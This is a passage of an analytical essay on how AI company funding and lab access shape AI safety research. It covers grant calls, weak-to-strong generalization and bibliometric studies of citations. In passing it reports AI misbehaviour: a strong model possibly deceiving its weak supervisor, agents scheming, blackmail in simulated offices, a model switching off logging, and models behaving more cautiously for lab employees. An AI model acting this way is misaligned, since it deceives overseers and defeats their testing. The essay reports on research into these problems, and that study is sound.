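The government's agenda looks more independent. Benjamin Hilton (2025), introducing *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, wrote that it deliberately focused on areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates", and he hoped the list would be a new contribution to the field. The institute arranged its questions by discipline so that an economist or a complexity theorist could go straight to the relevant part.

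The laboratories are still indirectly involved. The institute sends applicants who want more ideas to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and Redwood's chief executive is one of the expert advisers who guide the programme's research focus. Many of the institute's questions concern scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work that is too hard for them to check alone. The institute explains in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it and its collaborators had worked on that area most, and it warns readers not to treat the extra detail as a sign of importance. Its selection criteria may weaken that warning, because the institute "particularly" welcomes proposals that match its priority areas.

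Scalable oversight also appears in OpenAI's call and in the AI Safety Fund's call on agents. The companies' priorities may have spread to a public funder, or it may equally be that people who think hard about advanced AI tend to arrive at the same problem.

None of the topics in these calls concerns the conduct of AI companies. No funder asked whether a company's public statements match its private evidence, whether a release date shortens safety testing, how owning shares affects the judgement of staff, or what companies ask of lawmakers. The closest topic is oversight and accountability, in the AI Safety Fund's call on agents, but it covers ways to track what AI agents do inside the organisations that use them. Both of the Alignment Project's goals concern the actions of AI systems.

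The funded projects fit the same pattern. None of the 11 that the Frontier Model Forum announced in December 2025 has a title that refers to a company's behaviour. The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of AI agents. In the Alignment Project, the economists Bergemann and Morris are designing institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed AI systems. Funders are willing to pay for research on rules and incentives when AI systems are the main subject.

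The AI Safety Fund promised in all three of its calls that critical views of its backers would not prevent an award. A professor who thinks Anthropic is reckless could therefore have applied for money to test Claude's hacking skills, but the calls had no suitable heading for a study of why Anthropic released Claude when it did.

It is harder to establish that this is a nondecision in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. The calls are for technical research, and a study of deadlines and share ownership might belong to sociology or economics. Some people certainly want answers about company conduct. METR, for example, compared Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed. The omission is documented, but there is no evidence that researchers considered proposing such studies to these funders and decided against it, so discouragement is only an inference.

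### Weak-to-strong generalization

Weak-to-strong generalization is a good topic for tracing a company's influence, because OpenAI introduced the idea and offered to fund research on it the same day.

People may one day have to supervise AI systems far more capable than themselves. Today a programmer can usually tell whether a model's short program does what it should. If a future model wrote a million lines of complicated code, the programmer might not know whether it was safe to run. Researchers can't test supervision of such models yet, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a weak model supervise a strong one as a substitute for a human supervising a future system.

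Burns and colleagues trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels, including the mistakes. The large model was like a gifted student with a mediocre teacher. It might copy the teacher's mistakes, or it might work out what the teacher was trying to convey and do better. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out the best it could do.

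They measured success as the share of the gap between teacher and best possible student that the actual student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student 75 per cent and the best possible student 90 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

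With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered around half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward confident answers, even where they contradicted the teacher. The results were much worse on the task closest to OpenAI's business, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer. The analogy also has weaknesses. A superhuman model may be very good at imitating human errors, whereas little in the training of today's large models teaches them to imitate small ones. Today's models are also trained on a great deal of competent human writing, which may make their abilities easier to bring out.

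OpenAI tried hard to attract others to the subject. A few days before the launch, Burns (2023), in a talk also called *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, announced more than $2 million in prizes for the best follow-up work and $7 million in grants for alignment research more broadly. More than a fifth of the money would have gone to work following up a single paper. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and moved that money into the general grants. But on 14 December, in *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI published its code, announced the grants and wrote that it was "especially excited" to support research on this topic.

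Burns gave academics several reasons besides money to work on the problem. He said it needed little computing, did not require knowing the alignment literature, and resembled ordinary machine learning more than any other alignment problem he knew. He added, "I think you can do much better than us." A doctoral student could download the code that week and try to beat OpenAI's score without applying for anything.

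Courtney Clayton of the University of Virginia reported that OpenAI received 2,700 proposals and funded 50, just under 2 per cent. One grant went to the university's Yu Meng, who planned to study how AI can learn from incomplete or inconsistently labelled data, and to compare training data from humans with training data from AI. That is close to OpenAI's favoured topic. Another went to a group working on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), a doctoral student's own research agenda formed the core of that proposal. These two cases can't show how the other 48 grants were divided among the topics, but they show that OpenAI funded more than variations on its own paper.

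The first follow-up papers came too soon to have resulted from the grants. Applications closed on 18 February 2024, and OpenAI had promised answers within four weeks. Also in February, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, which they called a follow-up to OpenAI's work. They tried to improve the teacher by combining several weak models.

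*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which first appeared in March, acknowledges the Superalignment grants and a Microsoft research programme. It studies a variant that Burns and colleagues had named in their paper, in which the supervisor can label only the easy examples. Even if OpenAI approved this grant as soon as applications closed, the researchers must have done most of the work behind the first version before the money arrived. The grant may have allowed them to continue, but it is very unlikely to have given them the idea.

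Other sponsors paid for much of the later work:

| Paper | Date | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|
| *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* | March 2024 | OpenAI, Microsoft; some authors also had Google or public support |
| *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | May 2024 | Simons Investigator Awards |
| *Super(ficial)-alignment* | June 2024 | National Natural Science Foundation of China, Beijing Nova Program |
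| *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* | January 2025 | Simons Investigator Awards, US National Science Foundation |

These four papers are not a representative sample, but they show that the topic didn't depend on OpenAI's money. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) started a line of mathematical work that relates the student's improvement to how much it disagrees with its teacher, and *Relating Misfit to Gain* (2025) extended it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) raised the possibility that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor. FAR.AI used money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to fund a Berkeley researcher who was applying weak-to-strong generalization to chess and Go.

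Outside researchers went beyond confirming OpenAI's findings. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) found that a strong model trained directly on a weak teacher's labels learns to copy the teacher's mistakes, which limits its accuracy. The paper proposed drawing out the strong model's own knowledge instead. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examined whether that kind of solution was the best available. It credits OpenAI with the term "superalignment" and the weak-to-strong experiment. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (January 2026) treated the topic as part of the core theory of AI safety.

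Even a competitor, Anthropic, adopted the problem, partly because it has a single, objective measure of success. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, nine copies of Claude tried to raise the score on two small open models. Two human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 97 per cent after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, their best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Anthropic released a test environment, datasets and baselines so that others could continue the work.

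OpenAI clearly changed what people studied, though probably more through its paper, code and reputation than through its grants. The score may be OpenAI's most lasting influence. As AI does more of the research, problems with a number to maximise will be the easiest to work on, and a laboratory that defines the number can steer a lot of research it doesn't fund. Anthropic has pointed out that most safety questions have no such number.

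### The argument that company money steers research

The case against company funding holds only if four claims are all true: companies' calls for proposals favour the companies' own topics, researchers respond to those calls, other funding doesn't offset the effect, and the resulting research differs from what the public needs.

The wording of the calls supports the claim that companies favour their own topics. Their lists are open-ended but can still steer applicants, because someone with a 2 per cent chance of success has good reason to choose a topic that the funder has called especially exciting. In the companies' defence, people who build frontier models may know best which problems are urgent. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is a partial counterexample, since the British government chose the projects.

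Showing that researchers change their questions in response is harder, because they may already share the funder's priorities. Bachrach and Baratz illustrated this problem with an armed sentry who orders a uniformed man to halt. If the man is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, he would have stopped for an unarmed one, so the gun had no effect and the sentry exercised no power. Similarly, a grant has no effect on the choice of question if the recipient would have studied scalable oversight anyway. Researchers may even influence the funder, because a company that wants good applications will write its call around what good researchers already want to do.

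A company can change what a field studies even if it funds only researchers who already share its priorities. Suppose two equally able professors want to study different questions, and a company funds the one it agrees with. Neither changes their mind, but only the funded professor can hire three students. Ten years later, there may be far more specialists in the company's preferred subject. Critics who look only for researchers who abandoned their own ideas would miss this effect.

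The claim that other money doesn't offset the effect faces a simple arithmetical objection. Company grants are a small part of the total, since one philanthropic grant to Redwood matched the whole Alignment Project. Let *s* be the companies' share of all funding, *a* the proportion of their money that goes to a given topic, and *b* the proportion of everyone else's. The topic's share of the total is then

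sa + (1 − s)b.

Suppose companies provide 10 per cent of all funding and spend 60 per cent of their money on scalable oversight, while other funders spend 20 per cent of theirs on it. The topic gets 24 per cent of all funding, only four percentage points more than if the companies spent the same share on it as everyone else. But if other funders follow the companies' lead and raise their share to 30 per cent, the topic gets 33 per cent. Other funders then provide nine of the 13 added percentage points.

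The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on whether other funders copy the companies. The history of weak-to-strong generalization suggests that they can, though they were following a research paper and might have done so without any grants. A company can also set the topics for money it did not supply. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a forum post, said that at least half of the $10 million came from Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, although OpenAI ran the programme. OpenAI's announcement did not specify how much came from each.

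The last claim, that the resulting research differs from what the public needs, is the weakest, because there is no agreed measure of those needs. Research on supervising systems more capable than people may be what the public needs most. Burns and colleagues noted that success would also make it more convenient to align today's models, which would help OpenAI commercially. The public has no reason to object to research that serves both it and OpenAI.

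The claim is more convincing for questions on which a company and the public have opposing interests. A laboratory gains much more from a method that lets it release a model safely than from evidence that it released the last one too early. If companies pay only for the first kind of research, the field could produce excellent technical work and still leave regulators poorly informed about the firms that use it. The calls leave out company conduct, which fits this worry. But journalists, regulators and METR also study how companies behave, so the public may still learn about it even if the companies' grants don't fund that research.

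### Separating steering from selection

If half the papers by a company's grantees are about the company's favourite topic, the grants may have steered researchers towards it, or the company may have selected researchers who would have studied it anyway. The best way to tell which happened is to compare funded applicants with those who narrowly missed out, because the two groups should be similar in ability and interests.

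The AI Security Institute already has the material for such a study, since 41 of its 101 shortlisted applicants did not get a grant. A researcher with access to the reviewers' scores could record what applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff worked on before and after the decision. The effect of the money would be the change among the funded applicants minus the change among the rejected ones.

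If the proportion of papers on a priority topic rises from 20 to 50 per cent in the funded group and from 20 to 40 per cent in the rejected group, the estimated effect of the grants is 10 percentage points. The funded group's full 30-point rise would overstate the effect, because interest in the topic was growing anyway. The researcher should also count papers, because a grant that doubles someone's output changes the field even if their topics stay the same.

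One programme would be too small to give a clear answer, so several funders would have to combine their records. If half of the funded researchers and 30 per cent of the rejected ones moved to the topic, a study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. OpenAI's 2,650 rejected proposals would help, although only those that came close to winning would make a fair comparison.

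Rejected applicants may also get funding elsewhere. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants for permission to show strong proposals to other philanthropists, so someone it turned down might carry out the same project with another grant. Funded and rejected applicants would then look alike even if funding had mattered a great deal to both.

This comparison measures the effect of receiving money, but not the effect of the call for proposals. Both groups read the same list of topics and wrote their proposals with it in mind. In the Alignment Project, all the shortlisted applicants also refined their plans with the institute's staff before the final decision. If the list and the staff's help led all 101 applicants to change direction, the comparison would show no difference between the funded and rejected groups, even though the programme had steered everyone in both.

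A funder could measure the effect of a call by randomly sending different versions of it to similar researchers. One version might list scalable oversight first, another might list the effect of commercial pressure on safety testing, and a third might name no topics. The funder would then count the proposals on each subject. This would cost little and would directly test the idea of a nondecision. If many researchers proposed studies of company conduct as soon as they were invited to, then they were already interested in the subject, and the usual wording of calls had hidden that interest.

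## What the published record shows

Nobody has published a comparison of funded and rejected applicants in safety research, so the best evidence comes from bibliometric studies, which count papers, authors, citations and funders. These studies cover a much wider range of AI research than outside safety research, and none isolates papers that a frontier laboratory supported. They can show what companies publish and how often other researchers cite company-funded work, but they are much less useful for showing what the funding changed.

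### What companies and universities publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington. Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers in OpenAlex, a free research database, by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". They collected Anthropic's research, which was missing from OpenAlex, and OpenAI's from the companies' websites.

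Strauss and colleagues started with 9,439 papers on generative AI. To find the ones about safety and reliability, they searched for keywords, including broad ones such as "control" and "testing", and then had an OpenAI model check the results. That left 1,178 papers, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. Another OpenAI model put each paper into one of eight categories after reading only its title and abstract. A paper on whether a model flatters its users could reasonably fit several categories, and the researchers found that some of these papers had been put under alignment.

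They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked for OpenAI, the company got half the paper and half its citations. The results for all generative AI research, including safety, were:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
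| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| University of Washington | 433 | 13,010 | 30 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote 30 per cent of the papers and received 60 per cent of the citations. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any university. But only Google DeepMind published more safety papers than every university.

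The averages for OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few famous papers. The data omit the citations of one of the most famous, OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. Including its roughly 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 480. Microsoft's average is almost the same as the University of Washington's, so working for a company does not by itself seem to bring many more citations.

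Companies can also keep minor work to themselves and publish only what they are proud of, while a university's total includes the minor papers that its students and professors write to build their careers. A company's average would then be higher even if its researchers were no better. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite press reports that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

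They found that the companies' safety work was increasingly concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. Most of this work concerns a model before its release. Research on bias came mainly from the universities. They also searched for papers on risks that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, factual errors, and mistakes in medicine and finance. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with any of these.

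Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, but the universities' figure was only 6 per cent. The difference also varies by subject. Misinformation accounted for about 1.5 per cent of university papers and 0.5 per cent of company papers, while hallucinations and other factual errors accounted for 0.8 per cent of university papers and 1.6 per cent of company papers. A company that sells a chatbot has a strong commercial reason to stop it from making things up, which the public also wants. All these counts depend on keywords, so they would miss a paper on emotional dependence that never used a word like "addictive".

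Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mixture of commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts catastrophic future risks first. Their data document the pattern but can't test this explanation. They also point out that only the companies have records of how people use their products. This more practical obstacle probably accounts for some of the universities' low figure. The imagined university group can run its office task 10,000 times with API credits, but it can't find out how often Claude switches off logging software in real offices.

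The data stop in March 2025, and Strauss and colleagues noted that the companies had published little on the safety of AI agents by then. That observation is now out of date, because the companies have since published research on blackmail in simulated offices and on monitoring internal agents.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

A company can pay for a paper without employing any of its authors, so Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked at funding instead of employment in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, using Scopus, a commercial database that extracts funders' names mainly from the acknowledgements.

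The extraction produced 78,333 funder names. One person looked up the most frequent ones, which made up only 5 per cent of the names but 74 per cent of funder appearances. This person marked a funder as industry if it was neither public nor nonprofit, so "Big Tech" in the paper's title includes companies that few people would call by that name. Software then searched the remaining names for close matches to the companies marked as industry.

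About 10 per cent of the papers acknowledged industry money, 51 per cent acknowledged only other funders, and the rest acknowledged none. The industry share rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have been moving from publishing at conferences to publishing on their own sites.

The clearest difference was in citations. The median industry-funded paper had 86, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also make a more striking but much weaker claim, that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 and 2 per cent for the other groups. This claim is based on the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* papers in a group have at least *h* citations each. They appear to have divided each group's index by its number of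 papers, since 570 divided by 4,801 gives the 12 per cent for industry.

This calculation gives larger groups lower scores even when their papers are cited just as often. Suppose that 10 per cent of papers get at least 10 citations and 5 per cent get at least 50. A group of 100 such papers has an h-index of 10, which is 10 per cent of its size. A group of 1,000 papers with the same citation pattern has an h-index of 50, which is only 5 per cent. There were five times as many papers with other funding as with industry funding, so some of the gap between 12 and 4 per cent comes from the difference in group size.

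Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and conclude that funding type accounts for 13.3 per cent of the variation. But the share of variation explained is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives only 1.8 per cent. Funding type therefore helps very little in predicting how often a paper is cited, even though median citation counts differ by a factor of two.

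The citation preference ratio measures the research community's preferences by dividing the citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if citations were spread evenly. If industry-funded papers made up 10 per cent of all papers and received 15 per cent of the citations, their ratio would be 1.5. The ratio for industry-funded papers passed 1 in 2021, but by this measure AI researchers still favoured unfunded papers over industry-funded ones until 2022. That is hard to reconcile with the unfunded papers' median of 10 citations.

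The paper measures insularity as the share of industry-funded papers' citations that go to other industry-funded papers, minus the average share for all three groups. The result was 2 percentage points. Because the average includes the industry-funded papers themselves, their share was about 3 points higher than that of the other two groups. This preference is small, and the other two groups favored their own kind more strongly. The phrase "greater insularity" in the paper's full title is therefore misleading unless it refers only to the growth of the preference over time.

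Industry-funded papers also cited newer work, though this difference is even smaller. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding, a gap of about seven weeks. With nearly 50,000 papers, even a gap this small can be statistically reliable, but it is unlikely to matter much to anyone who wants to know whether company money distorts research.

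### How selection can create a citation gap

Company money might explain the large gap between 86 and 44 citations, either by making papers better, through larger experiments, or by giving them more publicity. But companies may also choose researchers whose papers would have attracted attention anyway. The invented figures below show that selection alone could produce a gap of about this size.

| | Papers by famous groups | Papers by other groups | Average citations |
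|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded | 80, with 100 citations each | 20, with 20 citations each | 84 |
| Not company-funded | 120, with 100 citations each | 280, with 20 citations each | 44 |

In this example the money has no effect on citations. A famous group's paper gets 100 citations whoever paid for it, and any other group's paper gets 20. The company-funded papers average nearly twice as many citations as the others because 80 per cent of them come from famous groups, compared with 30 per cent of the others.

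A researcher who knew which groups were famous could compare equally famous groups and would find no difference. In real data, reputation is hard to measure, and so is the promise a reviewer saw in a proposal. A paper's subject also affects how often it is cited. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of the paper that introduced PyTorch, a widely used programming tool from Meta. Researchers cite that paper because they use the software. Selection can also hide a real effect. If a company chose to fund beginners, its money might double their citations and still leave them below the average for everyone else.

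### Professors' ties to technology companies

The most quoted figures on company money in AI research come from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) and are now six years old. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of the computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to include past jobs, internships, consulting and doctoral funding.

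Of 149 professors with known research funding, 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from one of the companies. When any financial tie was counted, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84 per cent). Among professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 32 of 33 (97 per cent) had such a tie.

These percentages leave out everyone whose record was unclear. Abdalla and Abdalla could not determine the direct funding of 118 of the 267 professors. The true share with company money could be anywhere from 29 per cent, if none of the 118 had it, to 73 per cent, if all of them did. For the ethics researchers, the share with any tie could be anywhere from 65 to 98 per cent. The unclear cases may well differ from the others, because a professor with a prestigious company award has a good reason to list it online.

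The 97 per cent figure also sounds more alarming than it should, because a summer internship 15 years ago counts as a tie. Direct funding is a better guide to current pressures. About 58 per cent of the ethics researchers had received it, the same share as among all professors working on AI. Companies do not seem to have singled out their potential critics for grants, at least at these four universities.

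Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which funded academics to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. But they pointed out that court cases had forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, and that no such record existed for technology companies. They therefore didn't claim that technology companies meant to influence research. They also warned that the four elite universities they studied may not represent others.

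No one seems to have repeated the count for AI safety researchers, or since Anthropic became a major funder. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) still relied on the 2020 figures, but it added a newer example of what such counts can miss. A 2024 article on AI policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The publishers later added a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies. A count based on listed employers would have put all five in the wrong category.

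### Joint papers by companies and universities

When a company's employees write a paper with university researchers, the company usually knows the results before publication and has a say in the research question. Joint authorship is therefore some evidence of both early knowledge and influence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used joint authorship to map the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, on the grounds that it shows collaboration more directly than citations do.

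Companies and universities write fewer papers together than the worry about company influence might suggest. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few joint papers between the five companies and six universities they studied. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), a study of AI preprints, compared the number of joint papers with the number expected if authors chose their partners at random. For example, if 80 per cent of authors worked at universities and 20 per cent at companies, 32 per cent of two-author papers would be joint by chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The actual number was far below the expected one in all three large subfields examined, and the gap had not closed as AI research grew.

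This is not very surprising, because people mostly write with colleagues at their own workplace. A random draw is a useful baseline for measuring change, but nobody would expect researchers to choose coauthors at random, even if companies and universities were on excellent terms.

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found little sign that companies change the subject of papers they write with universities. They studied two large AI conferences from 2010 to 2023 and took the authors' details from the papers, because databases often omit articles or details. Academics led most of the collaborations, and the content of the joint papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. This is modest evidence against strong steering, but the study covers AI research in general, and a comparison of broad subjects might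 not detect a move from one safety question to another.

The results also depend on how researchers identify a company. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) searched authors' affiliations for 171 keywords, including company names and fragments such as "tech" and "inc". If the search matched those letters anywhere in an affiliation, it would have classified Virginia Tech and Princeton as companies. The study also counted a paper as an industry collaboration if at least one author matched, so a paper written entirely by Google employees would qualify.

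### Affiliation, funding and access

All these studies share a weakness that matters a great deal for outside safety research. A study that records an author's employer, a paper's funder or the researchers' access to a company's models may reveal nothing about the other two.

Suppose the imagined university group has a public grant, $1,000 in API credits from Anthropic and four weeks with an unreleased model. Its paper would count as academic under Strauss and colleagues' method, and as publicly funded under Gnewuch and Ruas's method unless the group thanked Anthropic and Scopus treated the company as a funder. Neither method would record the four weeks of access, which may be how Anthropic first learned of the results and may have been the group's strongest reason to stay on good terms with the company. A funding study would also class METR as independent of AI companies, although its most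 important work depends on their cooperation.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A paper written entirely by Google employees needs no grant, so its acknowledgements might not mention a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas's method would then count it as unfunded.

Credits are especially easy to miss or misread. A group may not think $1,000 of model use is worth mentioning, and software may misinterpret the acknowledgements that do mention it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a paper on cooperation between language models, mentions OpenAI credits in its acknowledgements but explains that the Tübingen AI Center in Germany largely paid for them. Software that searches for company names could easily list OpenAI as a sponsor, even though it was mostly a supplier.

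Some papers disclose company support much more fully. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) states in its acknowledgements that Meta provided travel grants and logistical help, that the work began at a workshop Meta organised, and that Meta had no editorial input. Meta was then a leading publisher of open models, so readers had good reason to want to know this. They still have to take the statement about editorial input on trust, but they can see what kind of support Meta gave.

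Unrecorded support makes any real difference between supported and unsupported papers look smaller. Suppose supported papers get 80 citations on average and unsupported ones get 40. If a quarter of the papers labelled as unsupported had in fact used free credits, and did as well as the other supported papers, the average for that group would be 50. The apparent gap would be 30 citations instead of 40. In general, if the true gap is *D* and a share *m* of the supposedly unsupported papers had support, a study will find a gap of

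D(1 − m).

Nobody knows *m* for safety research. The formula also assumes that papers with unrecorded support resemble those with recorded support, which may be wrong if small credit awards contribute little to a paper.

Even an accurate record of funding can mislead. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation helped pay for Strauss and colleagues' study, which is very critical of the five companies it examines. The foundation also gave money to the AI Safety Fund, as did four of those companies, counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind as one. A diagram of funders would therefore link the critics to the industry, but nothing suggests that this link affected the study.

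### What became of the AI Safety Fund's grants

Another way to study funding is to start with the grants and look for the resulting papers. The AI Safety Fund should be a good candidate, because the Frontier Model Forum has published the names and project titles of the 11 recipients in the fund's second round. When the fund made its first grants in April 2024, the Forum promised that the results would be publicly available on the fund's website. The Forum's current page about the fund lists grant announcements and calls for proposals, but no papers resulting from the grants.

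It may be too early to expect much from the second round. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call closed on 20 January 2025 and offered between $350,000 and $600,000 for projects of up to a year. The Forum announced the recipients on 11 December 2025 but did not say when their work had started. A one-year project that began at the announcement would only now be finishing, and its paper would come later.

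The most promising match is with SecureBio, a biosecurity group that received a grant to test whether AI agents could carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm. In June 2026, six months after the grant announcement, its researchers published *ABC-Bench*, a test of AI agents' biology abilities. They found that models already matched or exceeded experts on some tasks, and reported that major AI companies were using the test before releasing models. They withheld one prompt, on evading the screening of dangerous orders, to avoid helping attackers.

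This looks like the kind of work the grant was for, but the acknowledgements don't show whether the grant paid for it. They list two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, followed by "additional collaborator organizations". The AI Safety Fund may be one of these, or it may have paid for a different test. If it did contribute, readers couldn't tell from the paper that four AI companies had indirectly helped fund a test that companies now use on their own models.

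*Corrupted by Reasoning* studies sanctions among AI agents, which is also the subject of the University of Toronto's grant, and its acknowledgements thank the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her lab for discussions about sanctions. But the paper appeared in June 2025, six months before the Forum announced the award, and it does not list the AI Safety Fund among its funders. It does list Schmidt Sciences, which also gives money to the AI Safety Fund. If the paper and the grant are connected at all, the paper more likely belongs to an existing line of research that the fund later chose to support.

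Tracing grants to organisations such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI is harder still, because they run several projects at once. A new Apollo paper on detecting scheming, meaning an AI agent's covert pursuit of its own goals, might come from its AI Safety Fund project or from work it would have done anyway. Public funders address this problem with grant reference numbers. *Corrupted by Reasoning* lists these numbers for several German, Canadian and Swiss public grants, but not for its philanthropic grants, so anyone can search for other papers funded by the same public grants.

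## What the public gains from laboratory support

Researchers can rarely trace a paper to a laboratory's grant, but they can often see what resulted from a laboratory giving evaluators access, because the evaluators describe in their reports what the laboratory showed them. Most evidence of a public benefit therefore comes from evaluations.

The case for laboratory support rests on four claims: some important questions concern systems that only a company can open to researchers, outsiders notice problems that a company's staff miss, companies act on what outsiders find, and the results reach everyone. Support could still do some good if one of these claims failed. A repair protects customers even if nobody announces it, and a finding that a company ignores may still be useful to a regulator.

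### Questions that outsiders cannot study alone

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies to confirm the slowdown. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko pointed out that this would rely very heavily on a field with no standard for a rigorous audit. But it is hard to see how anyone could confirm a slowdown from outside the companies. Outsiders can record when new models come out, but a company could delay its releases and keep improving models that only its staff use.

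METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research depended on the same kind of access. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team worked on it for 11 weeks, examining performance data for released and unreleased models, staffing figures, staff surveys and computing used in training, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. A customer could have measured the released models, but could not have known whether they were improving faster because of AI assistance or increased computing. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

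The estimate is still rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. What used to be a year's progress would take about 11 months at the low end of that range and about four months at the high end.

Much useful research doesn't need laboratory support. OpenAI wrote that "in many kinds of useful inquiry, labs do not retain a comparative advantage". METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025 with no company involvement, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, though it partnered with the developers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Researchers need a laboratory's cooperation mainly to study its unreleased models, its own use of AI and the evidence behind its safety claims.

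### Problems that staff miss

METR's May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report is an example of outsiders catching a laboratory's mistakes. Anthropic had argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how Opus 4.6 was used. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

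One miscounted answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Nineteen say no and one doesn't reply. If the company reports 20 noes, it hides the possibility that the last employee would have said yes. Even 20 real noes would be fairly weak evidence. If 14 per cent of all staff would say yes, a random sample of 20 would still all say no about 5 per cent of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

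METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. The review showed that Anthropic had reached a probably correct conclusion on inadequate evidence. This matters because the same reasoning might fail for a more capable model.

A model may also behave differently for outsiders than for laboratory employees. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. Krywko reported that the models tended to give AI laboratory employees more cautious answers, with longer and more critical reasoning. The average effect was small, but a company's own testers could be seeing slightly better behaviour than other users do. Older models sometimes wrote in their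 reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, and Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

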